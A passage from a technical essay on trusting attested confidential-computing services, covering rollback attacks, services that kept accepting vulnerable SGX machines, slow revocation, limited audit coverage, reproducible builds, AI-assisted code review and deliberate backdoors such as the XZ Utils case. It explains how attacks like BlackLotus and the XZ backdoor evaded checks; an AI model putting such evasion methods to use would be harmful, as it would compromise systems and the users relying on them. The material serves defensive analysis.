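### Does a flaw that needs local access matter here?

NVIDIA scored the flaw at 8.8 out of 10. An attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, but an ordinary account is enough. Cybersecurity Help rates all 15 flaws as low, while OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, rated the same bulletin high in a warning to its security contacts. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when the CVE entry came out.

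Host administrators have no account inside a confidential virtual machine. If the guest runs only a model server, an attacker has to take over that server before exploiting the driver flaw, and can then already read the prompts passing through it. The driver flaw would add control of the kernel, which would let the attacker access the memory of every other program in the guest and falsify later measurements. For a user who only cares about their prompt, most of the damage would come from the flaw in the server.

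The driver flaw is much more serious if the guest runs programs for several customers. Each customer already has local access, so one may need only this flaw to read another's data.

It is also unclear whether the host could trigger the flaw from outside. NVIDIA's public description does not identify the faulty part of the driver, and the driver reads some of its input from memory that the host can change. The "local" label comes from a scoring system for ordinary servers, so a relying party who distrusts the host would be prudent not to rely on it.

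Operators have to make this judgement with little help. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone who manages a financial company's GPU servers asked whether they had to install the fix, since the network had no outside connection and exploiting the flaw required local access. Every update required an offline transfer and formal approval. Going by the version numbers in the post, three of the 11 servers already had the fix and seven did not.

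The last server had driver 575.57.08, and the CVE entry does not list the 575 series. Both the older 535 series and the newer 580 series have the flaw, so 575.57.08 very probably has it too. A policy that rejected only the listed versions would accept this driver.

### When the host chooses the version

In the example, the verifier accepts both A and B from 2 to 23 June. If the operator is honest, this just allows time to move from A to B. But the host starts the guest, so a hostile host can choose to start whichever accepted version is weakest. Suppose 99 of the operator's 100 servers have moved to B. A user whose request goes to a random server has a 1% chance of reaching A, but a hostile host can send every request there.

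In a rollback attack, the attacker returns a system to an older approved version in order to exploit it. The attacker does not have to find a new flaw, and often does not have to write the exploit either. Rollback is awkward to prevent with hashes because they do not show which of two versions is newer. A verifier can require a minimum version number, such as for the processor's firmware, but it has to remove old hashes from its list one at a time.

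The largest study of rollback, *Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024), examined trusted applications on phones. These are small programs that run in a protected part of the processor and handle things like PINs, fingerprints and payments. The phone loads one only if it has the manufacturer's signature. When the manufacturer fixes a flaw, the old version still has a valid signature, so an attacker who controls Android can load it instead of the new one. To prevent this, the phone can store a counter with the lowest version it will accept, and the manufacturer can raise the counter after a fix.

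Busch and colleagues collected 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together had more than 65% of the Android market. The images contained 35,541 copies of trusted applications. The researchers checked these for 37 publicly known flaws and found 2,582 vulnerable copies. Even with the newest firmware, 29 of the 51 models would still load at least one vulnerable version, and there were 265 such cases in all. Only Samsung used the counters, and when it raised one to block a flawed version, it did so on average 99 days after publishing the flaw.

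They then tried this on real phones. On a fully updated Samsung Galaxy S10, all seven vulnerable applications they tried loaded, and six crashed when attacked. They then took control of one application on the S10 and another on a Xiaomi Redmi 9A. The Redmi had never shipped with that application, but the phone accepted a copy taken from another model's firmware.

Samsung told the researchers that it protects models released after the Galaxy S22 but cannot apply the change to the older phones they had reported. Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo had not replied when the paper came out. In December 2025, the follow-up paper *Not To Be Trusted* described the same attack still working on a Xiaomi Redmi Note 11S, as the first step towards making the phone accept any PIN.

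Criminals have used rollback as well. The security company ESET analysed BlackLotus, malware that takes over a Windows computer before Windows starts, on its blog (WeLiveSecurity, 2023). Secure Boot should prevent this by blocking startup files that lack a valid signature. BlackLotus bypasses it with an old copy of Microsoft's own boot manager, which has a genuine signature and a known flaw. The malware exploits the flaw to install its own key, after which the computer accepts the malware at every start.

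Microsoft fixed the flaw that BlackLotus exploits in January 2022. Somebody published working exploit code in August, and by October a seller was offering BlackLotus on hacking forums for $5,000. When ESET published its analysis in March 2023, the vulnerable files were still missing from the list of revoked software that computers check at startup, so BlackLotus worked even on fully updated Windows 11 machines. An attacker first needed administrator rights or physical access, and ESET had found few samples.

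A verifier that compared measurements with an exact list of current boot managers would have detected the old one by its different hash, but a verifier that accepted anything signed by Microsoft would have missed it. Windows can tie its disk encryption, BitLocker, to the measurements in the computer's TPM, so that a changed startup file triggers a request for a recovery key. The malware's author seems to have anticipated this. The BlackLotus installer turns BitLocker off before it restarts the computer, so the victim never sees the request.

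### Services that accepted machines known to be vulnerable

In the phone and Windows cases, the attacker brought back old software. Services have also kept accepting hardware after its flaws became public. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, from sgx.fail, documents this for two products that relied on Intel's SGX enclaves.

One example is Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions. The enclave on every participating machine holds the same master key. On 9 August 2022, two flaws in Intel processors that let attackers extract secrets from enclaves became public. Researchers bought a cheap PC with a vulnerable processor and registered it by following the network's ordinary instructions. The PC passed attestation, and they extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since that chain began.

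The PC passed because Intel's attestation service still classed such machines as trusted two months after the disclosure. Intel delays rejecting unpatched machines to give manufacturers time to distribute updates, and it had planned to wait until March 2023. After hearing from the researchers, it moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. Secret Network stopped all new registrations on 4 October, three days after the researchers contacted it.

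That still left 56 days in which anyone could have registered a vulnerable machine. The network's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, but this estimate would miss anyone who had taken care to hide. An attacker who got a sealed copy of the key in that time can extract the key years later. Rejecting the machine now doesn't protect old transactions, and nobody can guarantee their privacy any more. The network now requires patched hardware, and at the time of the report it was developing a way to change the key to protect new transactions.

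The other product was PowerDVD, which plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs and uses SGX to protect the keys that decrypt them. Intel's service correctly reported unpatched machines as out of date, but PowerDVD's maker, CyberLink, accepted them anyway. The researchers extracted the attestation keys from one such machine, used them to forge reports and obtained the disc keys. They expected PowerDVD to keep accepting unpatched machines, because CyberLink could not reasonably ask people to update their computer's firmware before watching a film.

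In both cases the flaw was in the processor, so once the processor was out of date, its reports could no longer be trusted to be genuine. The researchers used the stolen keys to produce valid reports for programs running outside any enclave.

### Why removal is slow

The simplest reason is that removing an approved value stops every machine that still depends on it. If the operator in the example had removed A on 19 May, no server could have started a guest until B was ready. Even with B ready, a careful operator updates a few servers first in case it has problems, and the verifier has to accept both versions until every server runs B. With more than 20 kernel CVEs a day, an operator also has to decide which flaws justify replacing the approved version.

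Updates often depend on other updates. NVIDIA warns that driver 595.71.05 will not start on some Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, if their firmware is too old. Operators with these GPUs have to update the firmware before installing the fixed driver, and checking the GPU's own report then requires new reference values. In the SGX study, computer makers took almost two months to release updates for six major flaws after they became public, and some products never got an update.

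Sealed data also delays the blocking of an old version. A program seals data by encrypting it with a key that the hardware releases only under set conditions, commonly that the machine has a particular measurement. This prevents a thief from opening the data with different software, but it also prevents the next version of the same program from opening it. Someone has to run the old version once more to transfer the data, or keep a separate recovery key. If the operator blocks the old version before either happens, the data is lost.

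Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) describes the company's response to BlackLotus, which began in May 2023 with protections that administrators had to turn on by hand. Microsoft first tried to block the vulnerable boot managers individually. In April 2024 it switched to revoking the 2011 certificate used to sign all of its older boot managers, which is more reliable but blocks every old installation disc and recovery drive. Some HP computers need new firmware before the revocation, some VMware virtual machines fail to start after it, and some computers ask for their BitLocker recovery key. Even reformatting the disk does not undo the revocation.

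Microsoft still leaves the revocation off by default. It has promised six months' notice before making the revocation compulsory, and its guidance lists the date for that change as "to be announced". The 2011 certificates began to expire in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, computers without the 2023 replacements will keep starting normally but cannot receive new revocation lists.

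Removal can also help attackers. Busch and colleagues found that Samsung's early counter increases often coincided with critical flaws, so anyone who watched the counters could tell which applications to study. Samsung raised the counter for a video-protection application on its Galaxy A10 after fixing a critical flaw. It never did so on the S10, A40 or S20, which used the same code, so the increase pointed attackers to a flaw they could still exploit on those phones. The researchers recommend raising the counter on all affected products before publishing the flaw.

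Some of these delays are hard to avoid, but the consequences also fall on different people. An operator who removes a value too early causes an outage that every customer notices. If the operator removes it too late, the customers bear most of the risk, and they may never find out if someone reads their data.

### What the owner of the list can know

In the cases so far, the flaws were public and the list's owner could have acted sooner. But an owner can act only on flaws it knows about, and software makers usually learn about flaws well before their customers do. On 5 December 2021, Intel learned of one of the two flaws that exposed Secret Network, eight months before that flaw became public. NVIDIA reserved the number CVE-2026-24187 on 21 January 2026, 62 days before it released the first stable 595 driver with the flaw. Companies sometimes reserve numbers before they need them, so NVIDIA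 may not have known about the flaw that early, but it knew by the time it released the fix in April.

Makers have a good reason to keep a flaw secret until there is a fix, since announcing it earlier would help attackers more than users. But attackers can find the flaw independently, and until it is announced, a verifier has no grounds to give the IETF draft's warning for recognised code with known flaws.

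An owner who accepts only the newest release can benefit from what the maker knows, even if the maker hasn't disclosed it. An operator who switched to every new driver within a week would have stopped using image A by 5 May, two weeks before the disclosure. Approvals that expire automatically, like Meta's, have a similar effect. However, accepting only the newest release leaves little time to examine it, and it may contain new flaws. This rule would also be hard to follow on the financial company's closed network.

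No version policy protects against a flaw that nobody has found. Intel's TDX module is a good example because experts have reviewed it repeatedly. This Intel-signed program keeps the host out of each confidential virtual machine, and customers cannot replace it with one they trust more. In a review of version 1.0 before its release, Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud confirmed 10 vulnerabilities. Microsoft and Intel later examined 29 possible lines of attack on version 1.5 and confirmed six. Three of these defeated TDX's main purpose, protecting the guest, by letting an attacker either forge the guest's attestation data or take over the whole module.

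Google and Intel then spent five months of 2025 reviewing version 1.5. The results are in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, by Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026). SecurityWeek reports that the team reviewed the code by hand and with custom tools and off-the-shelf AI, and found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser bugs and weaknesses. One of the five vulnerabilities was in the feature that moves a running virtual machine to another server. According to CRN's *Intel*, a malicious host could exploit this vulnerability to switch the virtual machine into debug mode and read its entire decrypted memory. The host could do this after the virtual machine had completed attestation, so the customer would already have seen a valid report.

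Intel (2026) published its advisory, rated high severity, on 10 February 2026 and has patched all five flaws. The review took place in the second and third quarters of 2025, so Intel and Google knew about the flaws for months while other customers kept accepting the module. On 11 August, Intel issued another advisory with the same rating. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) describes several TDX firmware flaws published that day, which could let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory, and reports that Google has updated its servers.

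Some of these findings involve new features, such as moving running machines between servers, which version 1.5 introduced. Even so, each review found serious flaws in code that Intel had already checked. On 10 August 2026, someone who had followed every public advisory would have had no reason to reject the modules that Intel declared vulnerable the next day.

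## How much of the measured code anyone has examined

Intel's TDX module has had several long reviews by outside experts. Most of the software in a confidential virtual machine gets much less attention, mainly because there is so much of it.

### How long the reading would take

A common rule of thumb is that a careful reviewer reads a few hundred lines of code an hour. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work, to read the Linux kernel's 30 million lines. In 12 weeks of 40 hours, the same person would read 144,000 lines, or about 0.5% of the kernel.

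The estimates in earlier sections give some smaller targets:

| What to read | Lines | One reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| The whole kernel | 30 million | 50 years |
| The part that a guest runs | 3 to 5 million | 5 to 8 years |
| The net growth of the kernel in one release | About 400,000 | 8 months |
| The code around each place where the guest takes in data from the host | At least 75,000 | 6 weeks or more |

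A new kernel comes out every nine or ten weeks, so three or four people would have to read full-time to keep up with its growth. They would also have to reread old lines that developers had changed.

The 50-year estimate is too high for a particular guest, because most of the kernel's code never gets compiled into it or loaded. The estimate is too low in other ways. It allows for only one reading, but a second person should read the same code because reviewers miss things. It also assumes that a reviewer can judge each line on its own, although some flaws exist only in the way two components work together. A guest with 100 loaded modules has 4,950 pairs. Most pairs never interact, but somebody has to work out which ones do.

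### Two audits of the same service

Nobody hires a review team to read all the code, so reviewers choose the parts that seem most likely to matter. Two teams made this choice when they reviewed Meta's Private Processing. Hess and colleagues were the team from Trail of Bits, and the other team came from the security firm NCC Group. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) report the NCC Group team's findings in *Security and Privacy Assessment*.

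| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 person-weeks, plus five days checking fixes | 115 person-days, or 23 weeks, including checks of fixes |
| Issues | 28 (8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational) | 21 (3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational) |
| Fully fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Left out | AMD and NVIDIA firmware and drivers, Fastly's and Cloudflare's software, physical attacks | Outside dependencies, whether open-source or private, and the services of AMD, NVIDIA, Fastly and Cloudflare |

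If both teams had spent all 35 weeks reading at 300 lines an hour, they would have covered 420,000 lines. But they spent much of that time on other work, such as studying the design and testing running machines. Trail of Bits gave two of its 12 weeks to the design, six to the infrastructure and four to the code of the application and its virtual machine images. At the same rate, four weeks is enough to read 48,000 lines.

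Both teams looked at how Meta had configured the Linux kernel, but neither set out to review the kernel's source code. NCC Group compared Meta's settings with a public list of recommended ones, and Meta adopted most of the missing protections. Trail of Bits explicitly excluded NVIDIA's driver, and NCC Group's exclusion of dependencies presumably covers the driver too. Trail of Bits also did not comprehensively analyse the open-source software that runs the language model. The largest and most privileged parts of the trusted computing base were therefore outside both audits, even though Meta had paid for more scrutiny than most services get.

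Focusing the audits on Meta's own code is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, because that code was new and nobody outside the company had seen it, whereas many people already work on Linux. But a user who hears that two firms audited the service could easily assume that they audited all the code behind the measurement. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that even with more time "no such review could ever be exhaustive".

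### Can the overlap show how much both teams missed?

heise online's *Writing Help* adds the two audits together to get 49 vulnerabilities. Some issues are on both lists, though. Six are clearly the same, including a missing check on the version of AMD's firmware and the lack of an expiry date for approvals. A seventh concerns the unmeasured settings file through which the host could run its own code in the guest. Counting each of these once leaves 42 different issues.

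Biologists use this kind of overlap to count animals they cannot see. Suppose they catch 28 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 21 fish and find marks on seven. A third of the second catch has marks, so the 28 marked fish are probably about a third of all the fish, and the lake holds about 84. This method is called capture-recapture. In general, if the catches have n₁ and n₂ fish and m fish are in both, the estimated population is:

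N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

With the two audits as the catches, the estimate is 28 × 21 / 7 = 84 issues, so 42 would remain for somebody else to find. Researchers have used the method on software reviews, but it needs conditions that these audits did not meet:

- Both teams must search the same code. Here the scopes differed, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Meta was also still developing the service, so the code changed during the reviews.
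- Every issue must be equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.
- It must be clear when two findings are the same. NCC Group noticed that a stolen connection key would stay valid for a year, while Trail of Bits noticed that an attacker could reuse such a key with its old attestation report. If these count as one issue, m is 8 and the estimate falls to about 74. Without the settings file, m is 6 and the estimate rises to 98.

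The two lists also mix serious flaws with advice on good practice, so even if the figure of 84 were correct, it would not show how many dangerous flaws were left.

The overlap still shows that the two firms reported mostly different issues. Of Trail of Bits' 28 issues, 21 have no counterpart in NCC Group's list, including the malicious ACPI tables. Of NCC Group's 21, 14 have no counterpart in Trail of Bits' list. One of those 14 was that the guest would accept extra network connections from the host, which NCC Group considered one of its three most notable findings. If Meta had hired only one firm, it might have launched the service with a flaw that the other would have caught.

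The teams also disagreed about how much the shared issues mattered. Four of Trail of Bits' eight high-severity issues have a match on NCC Group's list, and NCC Group rated all four as low. This is partly because NCC Group's rating accounts for how hard an attack would be, which Trail of Bits reports separately. But for the settings file, the teams described different dangers. Bakos Lang and colleagues were concerned that somebody could change network addresses undetected. Hess and colleagues showed how to use the file to take over the machine, so a reviewer can examine a flaw and still underestimate how serious it is.

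### What outsiders can do with a hash

The auditors had access to Meta's source code, but most people who want to check a service don't have access to its code. If a company publishes only the hash of its image, an outsider can confirm that every user gets the same image and that the company has not quietly replaced it. But the outsider can't review the code, because nobody can reconstruct a program from its 48-byte hash.

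If the image is published, researchers can run it, test it and translate its machine instructions into a more readable form, though studying the translated code is much slower than reading source code with its original names and comments. If the source code is published too, reviewers can read that instead, but to confirm that it matches the measured code, they still have to rebuild the program and compare the result with the published image or measurement.

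This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a compiler writing the current time or the name of the developer's folder into the program. The hashes then differ, and the reviewer can't tell whether the mismatch comes from a folder name or from a hidden feature.

Hess and colleagues rated the lack of reproducible builds for Meta's images as a high-severity issue in its own right. At the time of the review, a Meta developer compiled the guest's bootloader by hand, and Meta's systems then fetched the file from internal storage. Even another Meta engineer would have struggled to tell which source code it came from. Meta has since automated its builds and records where each one came from, which helps the company and the auditors it hires, but outsiders still could not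 rebuild the images when Trail of Bits published its account in April 2026. Hess and colleagues recommended publishing the source code even before the builds are reproducible, because it would at least show researchers how the image is supposed to behave.

Meta keeps its models and their standing instructions private, and reproducible builds would not change that. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested that Meta deposit copies with a third party, so that if anyone later raised a concern, the copies could be used to establish exactly what the machines had been running.

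### How many projects outsiders can rebuild

In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild real projects that run in protected hardware. They took candidates from a public list of SGX software and from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces, then removed inactive projects and products they could not buy directly. This left 115, of which 95 used SGX.

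Of the 115 projects, 88 did not provide both source code and something to compare a build with, so outsiders could not check them. The researchers followed the published instructions for the other 27 and compiled 25. Seven of those builds gave the right measurement. With help from the developers of the rest, the researchers got three more to match. Outsiders could therefore reproduce 10 of the 115 projects, or 9%, and only 6% from public information alone.

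The sample probably makes paid services look a little worse than they are. It includes 31 academic projects, which are often prototypes, and none of those was reproducible. Of the other 84, 12% were. The sample also has only 15 projects for AMD's SEV-SNP, four of them reproducible, and three for Intel's TDX, which is too few to conclude much about confidential virtual machines.

Many of the obstacles were small:

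- Microsoft's CCF, a framework for shared databases, gave the right measurement once its developers revealed the name of the folder in which they had built it.
- The instructions for Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside SGX, named one version of Linux, but the developers had used another for the official release.
- The SGX version of the MongoDB database generates a new certificate every time somebody builds it. The measurement includes the certificate, so no two builds match.
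- Secret Network, whose master key researchers had extracted in 2022, signs its SGX enclave with a key that it keeps private. Anyone can read the source code, but nobody outside the project can confirm that the enclave came from it.

Wilde and colleagues never learned why 11 of the projects failed, because the developers did not reply. For one of these, they found that the folder name and the build machine's file system type both affected the result, and that correcting the folder name was not enough.

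The choice of build tool made a clear difference. Three of the seven non-academic projects that used tools designed for reproducibility succeeded, compared with three of the 57 that did not specify a main build tool. Newer versions of CCF and Secret Network for AMD's processors come with instructions that work without help. This suggests that most developers could make their builds reproducible, but many have not tried. Wilde and colleagues interviewed 12 SGX developers, and 10 said their projects did not prioritise or consider reproducibility. One of the other two called it an assumption the system depends on, not a feature.

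In the public cloud, even a customer who builds a reproducible image may depend on closed code from the provider. Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that all the major providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software. They also explain that on AMD machines, the launch measurement typically covers only the guest's firmware, unless the provider has set up the firmware to include hashes of the kernel and its settings. If the provider supplies that firmware and keeps its source code private, the customer can't examine the one component that the hardware measures directly and that every later measurement depends on.

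### Many eyes

Open source removes some of these obstacles, and its supporters often argue that it also leads to better review. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if thousands of people can read a program, somebody will notice each mistake and somebody will know how to fix it.

Several well-known flaws count against a strong version of this claim. Heartbleed, a missing length check in the encryption library OpenSSL, let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory. A second developer reviewed the change that introduced it, and a large share of the world's secure websites relied on the library. The flaw still spent two years in released versions before researchers announced it in April 2014. Shellshock, a flaw in the command interpreter Bash, lasted about 25 years. In 2021, researchers found a nearly ten-year-old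 flaw in sudo, the program that controls who may act as administrator on a Linux machine, that let almost any user become administrator.

All three programs were small compared with the kernel, and huge numbers of people used them. But people can use a program without reading its code, and each user could reasonably assume that somebody else had read it. At the time of Heartbleed, OpenSSL had one full-time developer.

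These cases show that permission to read code is weak evidence that anyone has read it carefully. A relying party that wants to treat openness as a reason for trust should look for named reviewers, dates and a description of what they covered. The cases do not show that closed code is safer. Outsiders found all three flaws, and public source code made that easier. Nobody can count the flaws still hidden in closed programs, so a fair comparison is difficult.

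Wilde and colleagues point out that a few skilled people could review the source, rebuild the program and publish the resulting measurement for everyone else. This is sensible, but it works only if such people exist for the program in question. For 105 of the 115 projects, they could not have rebuilt the program.

### Review by AI

An AI model can read code far faster than a person, and for much less money. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens (the fragments of text it reads) and a line of code takes 10 tokens. Reading all 30 million lines of the kernel once would cost $1,500. The model's own reasoning would add to the bill, but the total would still be a small fraction of 50 years of a reviewer's salary.

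Early tests suggested that speed came with many misses and false alarms. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of the kernel's file-sharing server, which contained a flaw Heelan already knew about. The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, and in 28 runs it reported a problem that did not exist. Given about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but it also found a similar flaw that nobody had reported.

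Three months later, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. Together, the seven finalists found 54 of the planted flaws, or roughly four in five, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Trail of Bits' system came second.

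Models have improved a lot since then, and AI tools found most of the kernel flaws behind the steep rise in CVEs in 2026. These tools are now too useful for a serious reviewer to ignore.

The scarce resource is now often the time of people who can check the results. If a tool raised false alarms at the rate in Heelan's first test, one pass over the kernel in pieces of 3,300 lines would produce about 2,500 of them. At two hours each, dismissing them would take one person two and a half years of work. Current tools are better, partly because they can run the code and confirm that an attack works before reporting it. But the results still depend on who uses them. The maintainers of curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026, after receiving a large number of worthless AI-written reports. By then, fewer than one report in 20 described a real vulnerability. A few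 months earlier, a researcher who used AI tools skilfully had sent the same project a list of problems that led to about 50 corrections.

A clean result from a good tool should make the relying party more confident. In the earlier example, the hospital thought that its analysis program X had a 0.6 probability of being good. Suppose a tool would find a serious flaw 80% of the time if there were one, and that somebody has weeded out the false alarms. After a clean result, the probability that X is good is:

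0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.88

This is a large improvement for a small price. To reach 0.99, the tool would have to find about 98.5% of serious flaws.

Running the tool repeatedly helps most with flaws that it has a reasonable chance of finding in each run. If that chance is 8%, 50 independent runs have a 98.5% chance of finding the flaw at least once. If the flaw is so unusual that the chance is 0.1%, 50 runs will find it only about 5% of the time. If the model cannot detect the flaw at all, more runs will not help, and neither will using other models that were trained on similar code and miss the same flaws.

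The 80% in the example is also hard to establish. DARPA's organisers could calculate a success rate because they knew how many flaws they had planted. Nobody knows how many flaws ordinary code contains, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. A clean result becomes less reassuring as tools improve, because an attacker can run next year's tool on the same public source code.

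## Deliberate backdoors in code with a correct measurement

Unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, someone planting a backdoor can choose to put it where the expected reviewers are unlikely to look. They can also run the reviewers' tools on it first and revise it until the tools report nothing.

This changes the value of a clean result. In the earlier example, the hospital's analysis program had a 0.6 probability of being good before it passed a tool that finds 80% of serious flaws. Suppose the other 0.4 consists of 0.35 for an accidental flaw and 0.05 for a backdoor whose author has already tested it against the same tool. After a clean result:

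P(good) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.05) ≈ 0.83

P(backdoor) = 0.05 / (0.6 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.05) ≈ 0.07

The hospital is right to be more confident in the program overall. But the probability of a backdoor has risen from 5% to 7%, because the tool's result made accidental flaws less likely and the tool could not have found a backdoor.

### Passing a backdoor off as a mistake

Some backdoors are blatant. On certain D-Link routers, anyone whose browser identified itself with a particular string could open the settings page without a password. Read backwards, most of the string is "edit by 04882 joel backdoor". In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon analyse this case and ten other real ones. They divide a backdoor into an input source, a trigger, a payload and the privileged state that the attacker reaches. In all 11 cases, the code leads explicitly from the trigger to the payload, so its writers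 can't plausibly call it an accident.

In what Thomas and Francillon call a deniable backdoor, that step looks like an ordinary bug, such as a missing length check. They conclude that nobody can distinguish it from an accidental vulnerability on technical grounds alone. This may be why none of their 11 examples is a deniable backdoor. When somebody finds one, it probably gets a CVE number and a fix like any other bug.

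In 2003, an attacker tried and failed to put a backdoor in the Linux kernel by adding two lines to a copy of its source code. The lines seemed to reject an odd combination of options, but one had a single equals sign where a comparison needs two. Instead of checking whether the user was the administrator, it made the user the administrator. C programmers often make this mistake by accident. Developers caught the change because it had no matching entry in the project's main records.

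### The Minnesota experiment

Wu and Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tried to find out whether Linux's maintainers would accept flawed patches that looked helpful. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, calls such patches "hypocrite commits". The researchers used a tool to search the kernel for "immature vulnerabilities", places where some but not all of the conditions for a vulnerability already existed.

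*Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, the researchers' later account, describes three cases, each with a real minor bug. In each case, the researchers emailed the maintainers a small patch that appeared to fix the bug but also supplied the missing condition for a vulnerability. If a maintainer replied that the patch looked good, the researchers pointed out the flaw and offered a correct patch. None of the flawed patches got into Linux.

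Wu and Lu presented the experiment as evidence that the attack is feasible. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board investigated in 2021 and concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch, which would make the experiment evidence that review works. The experiment was too small to settle much either way, and Jones objected on the blog *The Shape of Code* that three patches are not enough for any meaningful statistical analysis. Even if reviewers missed 63% of such patches, they would have about a 5% chance of catching all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

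The ethical objections were stronger. The maintainers had not agreed to take part, and many were angry when they found out. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting patches from the university, and kernel developers rechecked hundreds of its earlier contributions. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper but said they had designed the experiment to be safe and to take up little of the maintainers' time.

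Somsen (2021), a moderator of the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, raised the same objections to a similar proposal there. Such research deceives existing contributors, makes them trust one another less and gives them extra work, so researchers should first ask whether the project wants it. Reviewers who expect a test will read more carefully, so some deception is hard to avoid. But the researchers could have asked a few senior maintainers for permission and kept the details from everyone else.

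### How the XZ Utils backdoor got in

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in nearly every Linux distribution. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch, followed by more good ones.

In spring 2022, two other people began complaining on the mailing list about slow progress and saying that Collin should hand the project over. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. The complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else online, and Cox thinks the two were probably fake identities meant to get Tan more control. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

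Tan also gained influence over the project's automatic testing. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, feeds generated inputs to open-source programs and reports crashes. In March 2023 Tan changed its settings to receive the reports about XZ. In July Tan made the service switch off a feature that the backdoor later relied on when testing XZ. Cox notes that the July change may have been innocent.

On 23 February 2024, Tan added the backdoor to the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. Testing a compression library requires damaged and unusual files. According to a note in the project from before Tan's involvement, people had made many of these files by hand, so there was no source code to read.

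The files did nothing by themselves. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive containing a malicious build script that was not in the repository. An extra file did not look suspicious, because developers of C programs often add generated files to their archives. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, and found that only 10 used the archive that GitHub generates automatically from the repository.

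When a distribution built the package, the extra script decoded one of the test files into another script, which extracted compiled code from a second test file and added it to the XZ library. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that this happened only when building a Debian or Red Hat-style package for 64-bit Intel and AMD machines. A developer who compiled the same archive by hand to investigate would have got a clean library.

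The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH doesn't use the XZ library itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, the Linux service manager. Part of systemd loaded the library. Once loaded into the SSH server, the backdoor replaced a function that checks login keys. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

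CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in XZ Utils* (2024) lists the distributions that shipped the package, Red Hat (2024) describes the situation in Fedora, and AhnLab's *XZ Utils Library Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-3094)* gives some of the dates:

| Distribution | Details |
|---|---|
| Debian unstable, testing and experimental | In unstable from 26 February and in testing from 5 March |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | 7 to 28 March |
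| Kali Linux | 26 to 29 March |
| Fedora Rawhide | Red Hat told users to stop using it immediately |
| Fedora 40 beta | Had the package, but Red Hat believed the backdoor had not taken effect |
| Arch Linux | CERT-EU counts it as affected, but its SSH server did not load the library |

Most of these were test versions. Ubuntu, Amazon Linux and Red Hat Enterprise Linux told their users that they were not affected.

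The attack nearly failed several times. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd stop loading the XZ library in this way, which would probably have defeated the backdoor. In early March, a tool for finding memory errors began reporting problems in the new library. Tan published a misleading fix and then version 5.6.1, which contained an altered backdoor.

Andres Freund, who was not a security researcher, noticed that SSH logins on Debian were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the delay to the XZ library and published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0.

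### The same package in an approved image

Suppose the operator of a language model service had built its image from Debian's testing version on 15 March 2024, and included an SSH server so that engineers could fix problems. The operator would have measured the image and added the result to the verifier's list. Every machine that started from the image would have contained the backdoor and passed attestation. A tool that measured files as they loaded would have recorded the library as an expected file.

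The signature on the release was also genuine. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms that Tan created and signed the archives. Rebuilding the package from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

Which of the seven assumptions failed depends on what the reviewers read. If they read the repository, correspondence failed, because the archive contained a script they had never seen. If they read the archive, correspondence held, but examination failed because they missed the script and the code in the test files.

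A build from the repository would have produced a clean library and therefore a different hash, so comparing the hashes could have exposed the attack. Arch Linux switched to building from the repository on 28 March. But as Wilde and colleagues found, builds often fail to match for harmless reasons, so a reviewer might have attributed the mismatch to a folder name. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes a more direct defence, a sandbox that separates the stages of a build. Compiling a library should not require its test files, so the sandbox would have blocked the script from reading them.

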